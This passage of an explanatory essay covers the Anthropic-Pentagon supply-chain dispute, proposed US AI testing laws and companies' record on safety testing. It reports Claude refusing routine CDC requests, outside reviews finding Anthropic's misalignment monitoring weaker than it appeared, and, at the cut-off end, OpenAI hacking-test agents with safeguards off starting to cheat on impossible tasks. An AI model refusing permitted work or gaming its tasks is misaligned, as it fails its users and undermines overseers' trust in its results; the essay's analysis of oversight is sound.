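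More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and fears about the ban. Anthropic told the court that if the ban stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. It put the loss in 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon agreement. The ban threatened far more than the loss of the government's own business because the government could also influence what other companies bought.

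This was Anthropic's own forecast, and a court blocked much of the ban within a month. The company went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A smaller supplier with fewer commercial customers might not have survived a similar ban.

### The government's case

The government argues that elected leaders, not vendors, should decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can restrict what the armed forces do, but neither voters nor Congress chooses Anthropic's board. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

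Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to a supplier of essential military AI keeping control over its lawful uses, because commanders would then be unsure what they could rely on.

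Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, gave an example of this uncertainty. He said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the department could call them for permission to make an exception to one of the company's two limits. An officer in the middle of an operation could hardly plan around such a call. Claude had also refused some tasks for government users. In 2025 it refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

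This is a strong argument for buying from another supplier, because the department has to know what its equipment will do and shouldn't have to accept a supplier's view of military policy. It does much less to justify punishing a company that is willing to leave. Anthropic had offered to help with the switch, and the department could have removed the company's supposed veto by not renewing the contract.

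A lawful use can still be unsafe. The law may allow an autonomous weapon even if its model can't reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. Amodei's claim that Claude was not reliable enough was partly technical, and government evaluators could have checked that part. Neither court had to decide whether he was right.

The two sides also disagree about what Anthropic's terms forbade. Michael said on CNBC in November that the company did not allow its software to be used for weapons development, but RedState, which was sympathetic to the Pentagon, reported that Anthropic had permitted this use.

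### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March 2026 because it had to challenge each designation separately. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A group that included the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the free-market Cato Institute filed another, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in a personal capacity.

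| | Section 3252 of the defence purchasing laws | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| How | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious changes, taking data or other manipulation |
| Ruling | A district court in California set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, 2–1, on 25 September 2026 |
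| Finding on free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for its public statements | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |

On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the ban while she considered the case. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for speaking in public. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology when he announced the measures. Michael wrote in the department's four-page risk memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was becoming more hostile in the press. Two days later he emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

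The memorandum also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, a claim the government later dropped. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it. The department and its cloud providers also test each new model before using it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, but they offered no evidence that these tests would miss the tampering. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

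The D.C. Circuit appeals court was more willing to trust the Pentagon's judgement. In April it had refused to suspend the second designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military purchases during a war. Its final ruling depended largely on the word "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's "noble intentions" made no difference. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports his conclusion that, since Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system would "fail to engage".

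Many safeguards work this way. A developer could satisfy paragraph (d) of the hypothetical clause by training Model M to refuse hacking work. An agency that wanted the safeguard would not object, but a different agency could cite it as a reason to exclude the developer. The law also requires the government to find that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would do. In this case, the judges accepted the Pentagon's findings on both points.

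Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds restrictions into its products. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics contractor that won't send staff into a war zone without protection could now count as a supply chain risk.

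The two rulings are compatible on the definition of a supply chain risk, because the laws are worded differently, but they conflict on free speech. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit saw no causal connection between those statements and the designation.

The second designation remains in force, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. No later step had been reported by the start of December. Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed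 because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What the dispute says about safety testing

The two sides in this dispute disagreed about permitted uses. Nobody accused Anthropic of skipping a test, and the Pentagon also ran its own tests. The case therefore does not show that a government customer would let a company test less.

Anthropic's dispute with its customer bears on the duty to act on a test result. Anthropic had concluded, partly from testing, that Claude was unfit for two uses, and the customer threatened the company to make it drop those limits. A customer's interest can therefore differ from the public's interest in safety. The two don't always conflict, and a customer that wants fewer refusals isn't necessarily careless. The public also needs an effective military, and the disease-control agency had good reasons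 to want a model that would answer its questions. But an agency that buys AI for its own mission can't be counted on to protect a safeguard that gets in the way of that mission.

The retaliation objection is stronger, although the courts disagree about motive. Even if the Pentagon acted only over a contract term, the government went far beyond ending a contract. Its lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic. Lin also found that the department had broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment instead came from Michael, who was judging how dangerous Anthropic was while negotiating with the company for better contract terms.

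The same pressure could make companies accept testing. Tillipman notes that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed Executive Order 14409 in June, after every frontier developer had seen what could happen to a company that defied the government. Supporters of contract conditions want companies to fear losing federal business, because a testing clause would have little force otherwise. Critics argue that an official can use that fear for other purposes, and that outsiders may struggle to tell which purpose the official has.

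The evidence that the government depends on its AI suppliers is real but harder to interpret. Hegseth threatened in the same meeting to treat Claude as essential to national security and as a danger to it. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reported that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. By April the White House was discussing cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to use it.

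If officials believed that Anthropic might sabotage its models, they kept using a product they thought was dangerous because they needed it, much as the dependence objection predicts. If they didn't believe it, the designation looks more like punishment. A more innocent explanation for the Pentagon's continued use of Claude could be that removing a model overnight, in wartime, would have been riskier than phasing it out, but that doesn't explain other agencies' interest in Mythos. None of this shows that officials overlooked a failed safety test, which is what the objection is mainly about.

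### Separate testers, published standards and appeals

Supporters of government oversight reply that better institutions, such as a testing body separate from the agencies that buy models, could prevent much of this. Separation is the best answer to the dependence objection, because testers who don't use Model M lose nothing if an agency has to replace it. It also partly answers the worry that a buyer will want fewer safeguards. The Pentagon could still ask for a model that refuses less, but it couldn't rewrite the test results to match.

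Tillipman warns that a single testing body with early access to every covered frontier model could fall under the industry's influence and would be an obvious target for spies. This is one reason she would share the testing among accredited outside assessors.

Separating testing from buying protects companies much less against retaliation if the testers and the buyers answer to the same president. Trump's order in February went to every agency. The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created as an independent regulator, refused a request to authorise a Claude model. CAISI kept its testing agreement with Anthropic and had renegotiated it by May, so a testing relationship can survive a contract dispute. But by then Lin's injunction was protecting the company, and Collin Burns's brief time as CAISI's director suggests that the dispute affected the centre too.

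A published standard would make unequal treatment easier to see. The government conceded only after months in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'. If officials had been applying a public standard to every supplier, they would have had to explain from the start which part of it Anthropic had failed. Outsiders could also notice when an agency asked for fewer safeguards than the standard required. Publication would do less about dependence, because an agency could still leave the standard unenforced, although Congress and journalists could at least ask why.

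A right of appeal to a court mainly addresses the retaliation objection, and it had mixed results in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Lin blocked the ban 17 days after Anthropic sued. The D.C. Circuit, applying a broader law and deferring to the Pentagon in wartime, left the other designation in place, and the case was still open almost nine months after it began. A company with less money than Anthropic might have accepted the Pentagon's terms long before then. Appeals are also of limited use when the standard is secret. Tillipman expects that a company could challenge the visible terms of a purchase, but perhaps not the classified threshold behind them.

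Courts offer even less protection when the agency and the developer agree. If the agency wants a safeguard removed and the developer is happy to remove it, neither has a reason to go to court, and the people the safeguard protected will probably never learn that it was removed.

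## The case for a law that binds every developer

Advocates of general legislation want Congress to require safety testing by law. An agency and a developer could not then agree between themselves to drop it. A contract binds only a company that sells to the government, and only on terms that suit whichever administration is in office.

In September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, welcomed the suggestion of putting independent monitors inside AI companies, but wanted a law to require them at every AI company (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A month later he added that a company that puts safety first risks falling behind if its competitors don't have to do the same, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

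A law that fined companies for skipping the test could change the race between Model M's developer and its rival. In that example, each company gained $30 million by skipping the test, whatever the other did. If a regulator caught every skipped test, a fine of more than $30 million would make testing the better choice. If the regulator caught only half of them, the fine would have to exceed $60 million.

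Statutes also last longer than orders and contract terms. President Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by revoking an executive order, and Defense Secretary Hegseth changed the Pentagon's AI terms with a memo. Repealing a statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress.

Only the buying agency can normally enforce a testing clause in a government contract, so a hospital that a model attacks has no rights under it. A statute can give such victims a legal claim. It also has to define the duty in public text, whereas the threshold behind Executive Order 14409 is classified.

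### Laws that require a plan and laws that require a test

Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious incidents within 15 days and to publish a safety framework, which sets out how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation can't exceed $1 million, which is far too little to change the decision of Model M's developer unless the bad publicity costs it much more.

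These laws mainly require developers to publish a plan. California can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. If Model M's developer had promised twelve attempts at the network attack before every release, it would have broken the law by making only three hurried ones. If it had promised only "appropriate cyber testing", three attempts might have been enough.

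Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can catch a company that ignores its framework, but an audit of compliance may not assess whether the framework is any good.

California nearly adopted a stricter law in 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess their models, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to an analysis by the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but by autumn 2026 he wanted powers such as emergency shutdown orders and continuous oversight by independent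 evaluators, which were stronger than many of those in the bill. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that these are still recommendations to a legislature that returns on 7 December.

The European Union does require testing. Article 55 of its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally include any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attacks, and must reduce the risks they find. These requirements took effect in August 2025 and apply to American companies that offer their models in Europe. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion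 in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, enough to matter in the Model M example.

However, Europe's commitment to strict rules has weakened. In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, Stanciuc (September 2026) observed that OpenAI was asking for something close to the system the EU had just agreed to scale back.

### Five federal proposals

By early December 2026 members of Congress had several bills to choose from, and Anthropic had circulated a draft of its own. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of the bills. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy wrote the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, as Targeted News Service reported. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, but its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since revised it.

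Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November, according to MeriTalk. The details of Anthropic's draft come from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a release | By what standard | When it would start |
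|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary | Safety standards set by the government | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | The conditions for approval | Once a new Commerce Department regulator sets up the system |
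| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The Commerce Department, in an emergency | Imminent catastrophic risk; no binding safety standards for ordinary releases | Once the department licenses the verifiers |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, through recommendations the developer must generally carry out | Serious cyber threats, or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons | Once the Commerce Department writes the rules; each review then takes 30 days, or 60 if extended |
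| Anthropic's draft | The developer, then outside evaluators | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Once evaluators register with the Commerce Department |

The SAFE draft would put officials inside companies to enforce government standards, much as resident inspectors work inside nuclear plants. These officials would test models before a company used them internally and before release. CAISI could limit how quickly a company's models gained new abilities, and require that people keep overseeing AI research. Developers would be liable when their models took unintended actions against outsiders, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

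The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills both rely on independent organisations, but MONITOR requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model, while FRONTIER allows the release unless officials step in.

FRONTIER improves on an ordinary audit. Under the July text, large developers would need an annual audit of whether they had followed their own framework. Very large developers would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework would keep catastrophic risk acceptable if followed as written, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. This second check would catch a developer that promised only "appropriate" testing, if the verifier was willing to object.

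Under the American AI Security Act, a developer has to wait for the NSA to review its model, but it may release the model if the government misses its deadline. The deadline protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would lose its power over models it had no time to examine. Suppose the NSA has staff for four reviews at a time and eight developers submit models in the same week. Four of the models could reach the public without a completed review.

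Anthropic's draft sets the strictest conditions for stopping a release. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Model M broke into a simulated company network in seven of twelve attempts, which is worrying, but to stop its release the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that a billion-dollar disaster was foreseeable and near. Baker Botts pointed out that none of the incidents the leading laboratories recently disclosed had caused harm on that scale. Because officials can use this power only when disaster is imminent, it does little to enforce careful testing beforehand, although the draft also requires the developer to test.

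Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has suggested dividing the testing by subject. An aide told Roll Call that government experts could test whether a model helps with nuclear or biological weapons, while private evaluators could test whether agents deceive their operators (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This would reserve government experts for tests that need classified knowledge. Cantwell hasn't yet decided how to enforce the standards.

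### Delay, rigidity and the cost to small firms

An agency can put a testing clause into its next contract without waiting for Congress to pass a bill. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory government testing in 2025 (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*), but Congress still hasn't passed such a law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the House Science Committee approved eleven AI bills in July 2026, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow".

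The midterm elections made a law more likely, but it is still unlikely to pass without the president's support. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump has resisted binding rules, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. The Associated Press reported that lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws.

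A new law might then take a long time to start working. If Congress passed the SAFE draft in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028, by which time developers would probably have released several more generations of models. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three bills they compared, but call this delay its biggest problem. The emergency powers would help in the meantime, but officials could use them only once they knew about a danger.

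Laws can also become outdated or have gaps from the start. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and to report certain incidents. But it covers only systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), so the bill as written might not have covered the incident that prompted it.

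Congress can reduce this problem by leaving the details to a regulator, which can revise a standard faster than Congress can amend a law. But the more a statute leaves to officials, the more the duty can again change with each administration. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, made a related point in comparing Anthropic's draft with FRONTIER. He considered Anthropic's weaker, mainly on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but added that these are also the powers a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked, according to Mowshowitz in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

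This fear is reasonable after the Pentagon dispute. Requiring a judge's approval would address it but would slow the response. One compromise would be an emergency order that takes effect immediately but expires within days unless a judge confirms it.

The burden on small firms is easier to limit. The FRONTIER Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Under the July text, a developer would need a licensed verifier only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Few companies are near that size.

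Amuse on X accepted that the bill would spare small startups but worried about growing companies that later crossed the threshold. If only a handful of verifiers had licences, a new competitor might run out of money while it waited for an appointment. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office to check each year whether there were enough verifiers. There could well be a shortage, since few people outside the big laboratories can do this work. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, co-wrote a paper with a similar warning about "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Exempting small firms also carries a risk, because a small developer may one day be able to train a dangerous model cheaply.

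### Challenges under the Constitution

A company can challenge a testing law in court. The Fourth Amendment limits government searches, including searches of businesses, and Bullock thought the rules on evaluators' access in Anthropic's draft had problems under it. Companies could bring the same challenge against government evaluators with permanent access to their systems.

Requiring developers to publish information may conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make companies speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the amendment by making social media companies report how they handled certain kinds of controversial content. Test results are more factual, so a requirement to report them may be easier to defend. Developers could still object to being made to publish their opinions about which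 risks are acceptable.

State laws are more vulnerable to challenge than federal ones. Tech Policy Press noted that the White House issued an order against state AI regulation in December 2025, and Wiblin thinks a court challenge now threatens California's plans more than Congress does. Contract conditions avoid some of these difficulties because the supplier agrees to inspection and disclosure in return for the sale. However, the retaliation case against the Pentagon showed that the First Amendment also limits what the government can do as a customer.

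### When companies ask for rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements before its session ended. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote on the company's behalf that AI's growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He wanted common tests, independent assessments and incident reports, along with prompt notice to any organisation whose systems a model had broken into. The requirements would apply only to a handful of well-funded laboratories.

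In the race between Model M's developer and its rival, even a selfish company would gain from a rule that made both of them test. A request for such a rule therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that a company driven by profit will resist safety testing. Because a sincere company and a self-interested one are about equally likely to ask for the rule, the details of the request are better evidence of a company's motives than the request itself.

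OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published in June 2026, proposes that the most capable models undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the centre has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block the release. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the company could release the model without penalty. Federal law would replace state laws on the same risks. OpenAI also wants agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised evaluation, which would add a contract condition to the general law.

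| Proposal | What the company asks for | What it would avoid |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June and September 2026 | Compulsory evaluation before release, yearly audits, incident reports | A government veto, reviews with no deadline, separate state rules on frontier safety |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Compulsory testing, regular outside evaluation, public reports | A halt without a judge's order, suspension by other agencies, some state laws |
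| Dario Amodei's outline, November 2026 | Government power to block unsafe models, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that builds its own successors | A full pause or ban |

OpenAI's position has changed several times. In 2023 it openly supported licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In March 2025 it proposed that companies that volunteered for government reviews should get liability protection, including exemption from state rules on frontier models. Lehane told Insurance Journal (2025) that part of the incentive should be "that you don't have to go through the state stuff". By June 2026 it wanted the reviews to be compulsory and opposed blanket liability protection, but still wanted federal law to replace the state rules.

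OpenAI has also supported measures that its critics wanted. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* describes a campaign for state laws "that the industry can live with". But Nathan Calvin, a safety advocate often at odds with the company, was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed the compulsory audits in Illinois. It also backs the FRONTIER Act, whose July text allowed emergency restrictions on dangerous models. That goes further than the blueprint, under which CAISI could only make recommendations.

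People who usually sympathise with Anthropic responded more harshly to its draft. Mowshowitz argued that the company seemed more worried about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. He especially objected to replacing state laws with weak federal enforcement. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law, so its position is consistent only if its own draft counts as strong. The draft would also let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, so evaluators would still rely on developers for future business.

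Amodei's outline of 30 November is better evidence of sincerity. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. He also said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Delay is expensive for Anthropic because it must keep paying for computing power, though the waiting period would delay its competitors too. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that people can't control, replied that laws were better than blog posts.

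The companies' requests for compulsory testing contradict the claim that the profit motive will always lead companies to oppose it. But they support a narrower claim, that companies will resist rules that let officials stop a profitable release, because the rules OpenAI asked for in June and Anthropic drafted in October would both make that hard to do. Fear of political abuse could explain Anthropic's terms equally well. It explains OpenAI's less well, because OpenAI proposed that CAISI have no power to block releases at all, while a company worried only about abuse could have asked for a judge's approval or a right of appeal.

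## Whether companies have kept their promises to test

OpenAI and the other leading American developers promised to test their models voluntarily long before OpenAI asked Congress to make testing compulsory. Their record since 2023 is direct evidence of whether companies test when nobody can compel them to.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. The first, in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), was to test their systems before release, both internally and with independent experts. The companies also promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

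*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a more detailed text that lists what testers should look for, including help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, a model's ability to copy itself, and social harms such as bias. But the commitments did not require a company to hold back a model that did badly in testing.

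Sixteen organisations made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included most of the White House group's leading developers, along with xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, and to publish a safety framework explaining their assessments and thresholds before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the thresholds.

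The Seoul text covers all four testing duties, but it also allows a company's approach to "evolve" if the company explains the change publicly. Several companies have since used that freedom.

### Whether the tests took place

Wang and colleagues graded all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had joined a year after most of the others, came last with 13%.

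The average slightly overstates how well the companies did. Most of them got full marks on the four questions about labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. Without those questions, the average falls to about 47%. The average for red-teaming, or deliberate attacks on a model, was only 35%.

| What the company had to show in public | Companies that did, out of 16 |
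|---|---|
| It red-teamed its own models or systems | 7 |
| It brought in outside red-teamers | 8 |
| Its red-teaming covered all the listed risks | 2 |
| It reported its safety evaluations | 5 |
| It reported its model's capabilities | 16 |

A zero on the first three questions means only that the researchers found no public proof, which the companies had not promised to publish. Cohere, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for outside testing but not for testing their own models, which probably reflects what they chose to publish more than what they did. A point also does not prove that a test was good, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting a minimum standard. The last two rows are firmer evidence because the companies had promised to publish this information. Every company told the public what its model could do, which helps to sell the model, but fewer than a third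 reported their safety evaluations.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a newer comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. They graded against fixed standards and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The "risk assessment" grade covers testing both by the company and by outsiders.

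| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The panel may be strict. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. That could lower every company's grade, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between Anthropic's and xAI's. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that let customers download their models and add their own controls.

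Mistral still had no published safety framework in June 2026, 16 months after the date it had agreed to in Seoul. Its objection might excuse a low grade for safeguards, but it doesn't explain the missing framework. Z.ai had made the same promise and had no published framework either. These are the clearest broken promises in the record, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

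The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports about the tests themselves are truthful. Outside testers provide some confirmation. AISI and CAISI have both tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Although no law required it, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a METR pilot study in early 2026, which assessed whether the AI agents working inside the four companies might go rogue. The results are in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

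Outside testers have sometimes been given access late. Four developers agreed at a British summit in November 2023 to let the UK institute test their models before release. By late April 2024 three of them had yet to do so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". None of the other companies in the Future of Life Institute's index described how outside tests fitted in with internal use. A test that finishes before public release may still come too late to prevent harm during internal use.

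The leading developers have therefore mostly run the tests they promised, though no law required it. There is much less evidence of testing by the lower-ranked companies. One member of the panel found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessments, which included no data on the automation of AI research, and the panel found little or nothing to assess at DeepSeek and Mistral. A testing clause in American government contracts could apply to xAI, which wants military business, but is unlikely to apply to DeepSeek.

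### How good the tests were

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, and that it still tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the difference, since software can run thousands of questions overnight, but it is less convincing for tests that depend on a person thinking of something new. One tester told the newspaper that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

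The Future of Life Institute's panel found that no company in the index had run an uplift study on the flagship model the panel examined. Almost none had arranged a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

Anthropic has come closest. It now publishes regular risk reports, and METR has reviewed parts of them. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, in its first review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

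METR's October review covered the risk that models with unintended aims would cause a catastrophe in high-stakes work. Anthropic had judged this risk to be low as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with that as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

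This agreement should worry Anthropic's customers more than it reassures them. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do much damage, the risk will rise as the models improve, and Anthropic may lack the tests to detect the increase. The review is good evidence that a careful developer can run many tests without learning what it most needs to know.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any of the text. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which counts in the company's favour. But readers learned that Anthropic's monitoring might be weaker than it looked only because the company allowed the review to be published.

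Anthropic has promised outside evaluators a place in its offices, and the first will be the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators working inside a developer's offices should have no other significant business with it, a standard Accenture would not meet. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profit evaluators that would use their own money, which would partly address the conflict of interest.

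### Tests that got out of control

In July 2026, OpenAI's safety testing seriously harmed another company. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a benchmark of hacking tasks with the usual safeguards off, intending each agent to work in isolation. Nobody had noticed that some of the tasks were impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

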